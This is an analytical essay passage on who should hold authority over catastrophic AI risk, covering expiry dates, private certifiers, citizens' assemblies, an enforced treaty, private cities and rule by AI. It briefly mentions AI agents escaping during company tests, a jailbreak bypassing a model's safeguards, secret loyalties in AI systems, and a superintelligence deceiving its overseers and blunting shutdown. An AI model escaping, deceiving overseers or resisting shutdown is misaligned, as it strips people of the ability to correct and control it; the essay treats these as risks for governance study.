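The simplest way to limit a new state power is to give it an expiry date. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, gives mixed evidence that this works. Congress set sixteen of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Officials used one of the other two, a power to demand business records, to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A secret court repeatedly approved the collection after hearing only from the government. In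 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents about it to journalists. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it. The expanded power lapsed in 2020.

The expiry date eventually helped, but mostly after people knew what they were being asked to renew. Similarly, judges working in secret approved the programme for years before other judges, who heard both sides in public, found it unlawful. So an AI law with an expiry date and a right of appeal could still fail if the department's decisions were secret.

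Some secrecy is necessary, because a terrorist could use a full account of why officials blocked one model to work out what to ask the next. But the department could publish how many models it has blocked, what kind of danger it found in each and how long each decision took. It could show the rest to judges and legislators from more than one party. Developers should also be able to challenge a decision before a court that hears both sides, particularly if the government wants to destroy a model that nobody can easily rebuild.

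Divided control matters most if the fear is a coup, since a leader who has seized power won't respect an expiry date on their powers. Huemer mentions that American law lets a president order a nuclear first strike at any time without justifying it to anyone. The crews who would fire the missiles must work in pairs, so the system guards against a mad lieutenant much better than against a mad president. Officials designing controls on AI could easily repeat this mistake by watching engineers closely and ministers hardly at all.

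Davidson and colleagues suggest ways to avoid this danger. Several institutions should have access to the best AI systems, governments should buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier, and auditors should check AI systems for secret loyalties. Governments should also set rules for their own use of advanced AI. Such rules would have been useful in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which a supplier's contract set rules that Congress should have set.

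The Sanders and Casar bill needs more work to guard against too much state power. A single cabinet department would write the rules, approve the models and supervise their destruction, and the president could dismiss its secretary. The expert board would only advise. Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but it is unclear from their summary whether this includes the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. If it doesn't, the ban would give the government a monopoly on the most dangerous systems. Their definition of superintelligence includes AI that could overthrow the US government, but in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, the plotters may already be running the government. Congress could apply the ban explicitly to federal agencies, give the inspectors some protection from dismissal, and let the states keep their own inspectors.

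With changes like these, even strong powers over a few dozen companies could remain legitimate, but it is much harder to see how universal monitoring could. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use such a system, and Huemer proposes monitoring the officials too. But a system that monitors everyone also monitors the judges, journalists and opposition politicians who would have to stop its misuse, and whoever gained control of it would know what those people were planning.

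## Proposals to move authority away from the state

People who distrust AI companies, and also fear a state with too much power over AI, may want someone else to manage the risk. The second conclusion, that authority *must* pass to whoever can manage it, is stronger. But nobody gains authority just because a government has lost it, so each candidate's authority needs a separate justification.

Four questions help assess each candidate: whether it can reduce the tail risk, who authorised it, who can remove it, and whether it still needs a state to enforce its decisions or pay for its failures. A neighbourhood watch does well on the first three, because it deters burglars and the residents who set it up can disband it. But its members call the police when they see a burglar, so the watch would be a poor replacement for the police if they stopped coming.

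### Private certifiers with a public licence

Dean Ball doubts that government regulators can adapt quickly enough to write good technical rules for AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that governments license private organisations to write the rules instead.

If Congress adopted the plan, a new commission of officials and outside experts would license several private certifiers that had the right skills and were independent of the industry. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards. An AI developer could apply to any of them, or to none, and the certifier it chose would audit it once a year. While the developer held a certificate, nobody could sue it in tort (the law on injury and damage) for harm that other people did by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly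 negligent. A certifier could withdraw the certificate if the developer broke the standards. The commission would audit the certifiers and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations.

Ball defends the protection from lawsuits by comparing AI with other technologies that much of the economy depends on, such as the telephone, where the victim of a fraud can't sue the phone company. Liability often depends on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball argues that this test puts almost no limit on the liability of a company that sells intelligence, because people use intelligence in everything they do. He would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, including harm from a model that escapes during testing, so a certificate wouldn't have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face.

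Ball took much of the idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who described "regulatory markets" in 2023. Their private regulators also need a government licence and compete for customers, which should push them to invent cheaper and better methods, including some that use AI. Hadfield and Clark would require every company to choose a regulator, while Ball would let companies stay out. Anthropic would be among the companies regulated. Ball wrote his paper while working for think tanks and has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

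Letting companies stay out is a serious weakness for managing tail risks. The imaginary trillion-dollar company's own expected loss from a catastrophe was only $1 billion a year. If all the harm would come from customers misusing its models, protection from the lawsuits would be worth that much to the company. If a certifier insisted on the safety measure that costs $5 billion a year and halves the risk, the company would do better to refuse the certificate, unless avoiding smaller lawsuits and reassuring customers were worth another $4 billion a year. Ball suggests that legislators could weaken or remove the protection once the damage passes a limit such as $500 million. That would be fairer to victims, but it would give the company even less reason to join.

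Compulsory membership would solve this problem, but companies would still choose their own inspectors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the US government officially recognised the largest agencies. An official inquiry later found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Ball's answer is that developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers, because if the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection. But a lax certifier and a strict one will probably both have clean records after 20 years, so the commission would have to judge them by their conduct. And if all the leading developers used the same certifier, the commission might not dare to revoke its licence.

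Many governments seem to prefer legal requirements. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by outside evaluators, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

Perhaps the best argument for a scheme like Ball's is what happened without one in June 2026, an episode he interprets in *Leviathan Waking*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which testing before release would be voluntary. Anthropic then released Fable, a commercial version of Mythos with strict safeguards, and a few days later officials learned of a jailbreak that could bypass some of them. Officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model, and when it didn't, the government banned access to Fable and Mythos for anyone who wasn't a "US person". Anthropic couldn't tell which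 users were US persons, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide.

Ball thinks busy generalists who already disliked the company were badly placed to judge how serious a jailbreak was. He follows Hadfield in separating democratic questions, such as how much catastrophic risk a country will tolerate, from technical questions about how to stay within that limit. He would leave the democratic questions to politics and the technical ones to licensed experts.

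The certifiers would still depend on the state. A legislature would authorise them, a public commission could remove them, and courts would have to honour the protection they offered. Ball calls the commission "the source of all authority vested in the private governance organizations." The state would probably also have to help disaster victims whom the law no longer allowed to sue. This arrangement would give the public more control than the White House accord, under which no public authority supervises the auditors. But a government too weak to supervise a few AI developers may also be too weak to supervise their certifiers.

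### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

A licensing commission can't decide how much risk a country, or the world, should accept. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose putting that question to a citizens' assembly of ordinary people. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments.

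Landemore and Tang think developers and governments are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter would prefer a share of the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will leave for the hare. In the same way, each developer might prefer that everyone slow down but keep racing because it expects the others to race.

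Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of six companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another company races is worth nothing. A company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all five others will. If it is 70% sure of each of them, and they decide independently, the chance that all five slow down is only 17% (0.7^5), so it races. If something raised its confidence in each to 95%, the chance would be 77%, and it would slow down without being forced to.

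Landemore and Tang therefore want assurance rather than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They point out that evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, when the developers invite them in and set the thresholds.

But assurance works only if everyone prefers the stag. If getting ahead while the others slow down is worth 12 rather than 3, a company will race even if it trusts its rivals completely. President Trump seems to see the race this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. If they are right, racing is a mistake, but a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race anyway, however credible the witness is.

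An assembly could still tell governments what people want after they have heard the arguments. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Polls collect immediate answers, but assembly members can consider how much growth or medical progress they would give up for a slower pace. An assembly is therefore well suited to Hadfield's democratic questions. It is less suited to deciding whether a particular model can help someone build a virus, because its members would have to rely on the same inspectors as everybody else.

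An assembly's authority is harder to explain. Citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lot, so the public can't elect them or vote them out. A world assembly of 1,000 members would have about one for every 8 million people. Paraguay, with about 7 million people, would have roughly a 40% chance of getting no members at all. A Paraguayan might accept the assembly's conclusions because people like her had reached them, but she could fairly ask why those conclusions should bind her.

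Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), asked for less. It proposed a process in three stages, starting with a quick worldwide consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because no government can reach so many people at once. People would then deliberate with one another online. The third stage would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly. The result would be a constitution for AI with the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

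She acknowledges that a consultation of chatbot users might leave out much of humanity, which would limit the legitimacy of its result. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. A model that summarised millions of answers could tilt the result, and the first stage would run on systems owned by the companies whose conduct is in question. The later stages are meant to correct these problems, if there is time to carry them out.

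Landemore also says that assemblies need official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, which only public authorities can provide. In Ireland, one of her examples, a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that abortion be legal, but the constitution changed only after parliament called a referendum and voters approved the change in 2018. Governments and companies would also have to impose the penalties she imagines for a country that refuses to take part in the AI process, such as losing access to chips.

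*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises the debate for concentrating on deliberation and random selection, and prefers a view of politics based on "contentious publics", presumably people who organise and fight for what they want. If most Americans already want AI to slow down, their main problem may be that they lack power over their government, not ways to tell it what they want. An assembly might help by giving campaigners a clear demand, but they would still have to win elections or frighten politicians.

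### A treaty with force behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Nate Soares leads, supports coercion. His April 2026 post *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue ultimately comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky accepts that government rests on violence, but he defends lawful, predictable force as importantly different from other violence. He wants states to pool that force behind an international treaty that halts the development of superintelligence.

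Predictable force is easier to justify because people can avoid it. In O'Rourke's example, a taxpayer gets a demand, a fine and a prison sentence before anyone points a gun at her. She can end the process at any stage by paying, and hardly anyone gets as far as the gun. Someone who attacked a laboratory on his own initiative would give its staff no such choice, and other laboratories would carry on with the same work.

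Predictable force is also a better deterrent. Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion from a forbidden training run, but would lose $20 billion of equipment if inspectors stopped it. If the company thinks there is a 90% chance that inspectors will stop the run, it expects to lose $17 billion by going ahead. If it thinks enforcement depends on a minister's mood, and puts the chance at 20%, it expects to gain $4 billion, even though the threatened loss is the same. In the Fable dispute, the American government used a great deal of force but gave companies very little idea of how to avoid it.

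In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed that governments limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, track every advanced chip sold, and make no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. That would close the possible gap in the Sanders and Casar bill. He also wrote that governments should be prepared to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the limits, even in a country that had not agreed to them.

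A treaty has a straightforward claim to authority over its members, because their governments have agreed to it and, in democracies, voters can replace those governments. As a member, Paraguay would also gain a say over foreign developers that it can't otherwise control. But a treaty doesn't bind a country that never joined. The UN Security Council can authorise force against such a country unless one of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoes it. An airstrike without the Council's approval would need another justification, such as self-defence. Self-defence may be a good reason to stop something that could kill everyone, but it doesn't give the attackers general authority over the country they attack.

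Ball sees no path to a global system at present. He argues that the United States and China are rivals in too many areas, and that every country has a right to decide how to use AI unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. He also asks how anyone could police that limit without monitoring all uses of AI everywhere. This objection is stronger against rules on use than against a treaty on training, which inspectors could enforce for now by watching large data centres. Ball doesn't oppose diplomacy, and expects short periods when cooperation becomes possible, but he thinks countries with working domestic systems will be best able to take advantage of those periods.

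In November 2026, Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI, according to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). But he also said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither remark suggests that a ban is close, though governments have changed their minds about AI quickly this year.

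If the United States, China and a few others did agree, a treaty could do more than any other proposal here to prevent a permanent loss of control, because it could stop companies and governments from building systems that nobody knows how to control. It would do much less about dangerous models that people had already downloaded. It would also depend on its members' continuing support. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report that a country is breaking its commitments, but it has no army, so governments have to decide how to respond. A treaty of this kind would move some authority from each state to a group of states, but enforcing it would require more work from their police, spies and soldiers than they do now.

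### If the state simply shrinks

Authority might also leave the state without anyone deciding that it should. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond describes this as the default if American government keeps moving at its usual speed. He would instead prefer political leaders to adapt their institutions and keep them within the narrow corridor between despotism and anarchy.

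Hammond expects people to move towards private services because they work better. He cites New York taxis, whose share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in the five years after ride-sharing apps arrived. The apps' ratings and tracking replaced much of the work of a public commission. He thinks private security could spread in a similar way. Airports already search people and scan their faces, and travellers accept this because they want to fly. He forecasts that neighbourhoods will buy their own drones and facial recognition by the late 2030s, and that after 2040 cities will turn themselves into companies that scan vehicles for contraband, test waste water for engineered viruses and shoot down unauthorised drones.

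Some of these proposals would reduce tail risks, and in places they might work better than what governments do now. A city that finds a new virus in its sewers early can protect its residents and perhaps warn its neighbours. Hammond also correctly predicted that AI agents would get loose on the internet between 2024 and 2027, although the agents that did so in 2026 came from companies' own tests, and he had imagined something closer to a computer worm. But one correct prediction is limited evidence about what 2040 will be like.

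The residents of a private city would authorise it by moving in, and their contract would at least be clearer than the social contract. Their main power over the city would be to leave. Hammond says private providers are attractive partly because they can exclude people and needn't respect the same rights as governments, but this mostly benefits the people inside. In his forecast, few people go beyond the city limits except to travel between secure zones, and militias threaten those who live in the countryside. Someone who can't afford another city has no real way to leave, and someone whom every city turns away has no protection. Williams would say that such people have been given no reason not to fight back.

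Private cities are least able to deal with dangers that begin in another city. Suppose a country breaks up into 1,000 independent cities, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year of hosting an AI project that ends in catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). Even if a well-run city lowers its own chance to zero, the total hardly changes.

Hammond's story ends this way. Engineers in a free city in California finish training a superintelligence in 2045. They know it could be dangerous but want to turn it on, and Hammond asks who is going to stop them. By then the national government is too weak, and the other cities have no authority over this one. If a group of cities grew strong enough to inspect all the rest and shut down dangerous projects, it would be well on the way to becoming a state, much as Nozick's dominant protection agency does. So Hammond's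 forecast is better evidence against the second conclusion than for it, because authority passes to people who can manage many ordinary dangers, while nobody is left who can manage the largest one.

### Governors nobody can follow

AI might be able to manage the risk from AI if humans can't. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), Ball calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" that people have to tolerate because no civilisation we can conceive of could do without it. He then suggests that AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new kinds of civilisation possible. He says this intrigues him, but he doesn't offer a plan for it.

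AI systems could perform many of those functions without having any authority. A minister still answers for a tax office that uses AI to find errors, for example. Authority moves only when the system makes binding decisions that officials can't easily overrule.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems already have power of their own in practice, for example when they decide who gets a job interview or a loan. They propose treating these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, without assuming that the systems are conscious or have rights. They want the other three to check the power of AI, as branches of government check one another, so recognising that power would not mean letting AI rule.

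Tony Rost examines what would happen if a superintelligent system did have authority, even over a limited subject. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets six tests:

1. **Legitimacy:** it must have a defensible claim to authority beyond being very capable.
2. **Accountability:** people must be able to see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties.
3. **Corrigibility:** human institutions must be able to correct it or shut it down.
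4. **Non-domination:** the people it governs must have effective ways to contest its decisions.
5. **Subsidiarity:** it may act only where institutions closer to the people can't do the job.
6. **Resilience:** if it comes under strain, it must fail gradually rather than collapse.

A proposal that fails any of these tests is inadequate. Rost first applies them to existing bodies that are more expert than the public and don't depend on elections, such as central banks. Most legislators couldn't run a central bank, but they can hire economists who understand its decisions, and anyone can see whether prices are rising. Rost calls this rough similarity in mental ability *cognitive comparability*, and argues that theories of government have always implicitly assumed it.

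A superintelligence would break that assumption, and Rost finds structural failures on four of the six tests. Better institutions might fix the failures on subsidiarity and resilience, though subsidiarity would take constant effort, because if a system is better than every human institution at every task, there will always be a reason to give it another task. People who let it manage pandemics may soon want it to manage laboratories, then airports, then schools.

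Rost thinks the other two failures need new political theory. One concerns legitimacy. Rawls held that the state must be able to justify its power with reasons that citizens can follow, and Williams's demand for a justification is similar. A system whose reasoning nobody can follow can't give citizens such reasons, even if it is right. The other failure concerns non-domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On his view, people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. A permanently superior system could therefore dominate people even if it treated them kindly for centuries.

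An AI ruler might meet Raz's test of legitimacy, which requires only that people do better by following an authority. People could learn this from the AI's record without understanding how it thinks, though Rost doubts that they could still judge the record of something so much more capable than they are. Its handling of tail risks would be even harder to judge, because a record without catastrophes is such weak evidence that people would first have to live under the AI for generations.

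Rost also finds that the safeguards weaken together. Suppose a parliament, a court and an auditor each have a 90% chance of noticing that an ordinary agency is abusing its power. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss the abuse is 1 in 1,000. But if all three have to rely on a superintelligence's account of what it is doing, one convincing lie could deceive them all. A power to shut the system down has the same weakness, because it is of little use to a parliament that needs the system's advice on when to shut it down.

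Rule by AI also has a more basic problem as a way to manage catastrophic risk from AI. If people couldn't take the power back, they would have permanently lost control of AI, which is one of the catastrophes the arrangement was supposed to prevent. If they could take it back, they would have to keep a human institution able to decide when to do so and to enforce the decision, and that institution would have most of the features of a state.

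### Replacing the state or rearranging it

The four questions give quite different answers for the five proposals:

| | Could it reduce the tail risk? | Who authorises it? | Who can remove it? | Does it still need a state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensed certifiers** | Yes, for developers that join | A legislature | A public commission | Yes, for licences, courts and large losses |
| **Citizens' assembly** | Indirectly, if governments and developers listen | Whoever convenes it | Whoever convenes it | Yes, for money, official standing and enforcement |
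| **Treaty** | Yes, if the main AI powers join | The governments that ratify it | The same governments, by leaving | Yes, several of them |
| **Private cities** | Some local dangers, but hardly any from elsewhere | Residents, by moving in | The owners; residents can mostly only leave | Yes, to stop a project in another city |
| **Rule by AI** | Nobody knows | No satisfactory answer yet | Humans, if they can still correct it | Yes, if humans are to keep control |

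Only private cities and rule by AI would replace the state, and they have the weakest answers. The certifiers, the assembly and the treaty would change what a state delegates. Certifiers take over some inspection, an assembly advises on how much risk to accept, and a treaty lets governments do together what none can do alone. These three could work well together, with an assembly helping to set the limit on risk, certifiers testing whether developers stay within it, and a treaty extending it to other countries.

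Supporters of the second conclusion can't easily use that combination, though, because it needs a legislature that can pass a good law, a commission that can recognise a bad inspector, and a government that can keep its promises to other governments. If they think present states will never have these abilities, they have no reason to expect the three arrangements to work. Believing that states can acquire these abilities would give them a good reason to support the arrangements, but it would remove their reason for saying that the state should give up its authority.
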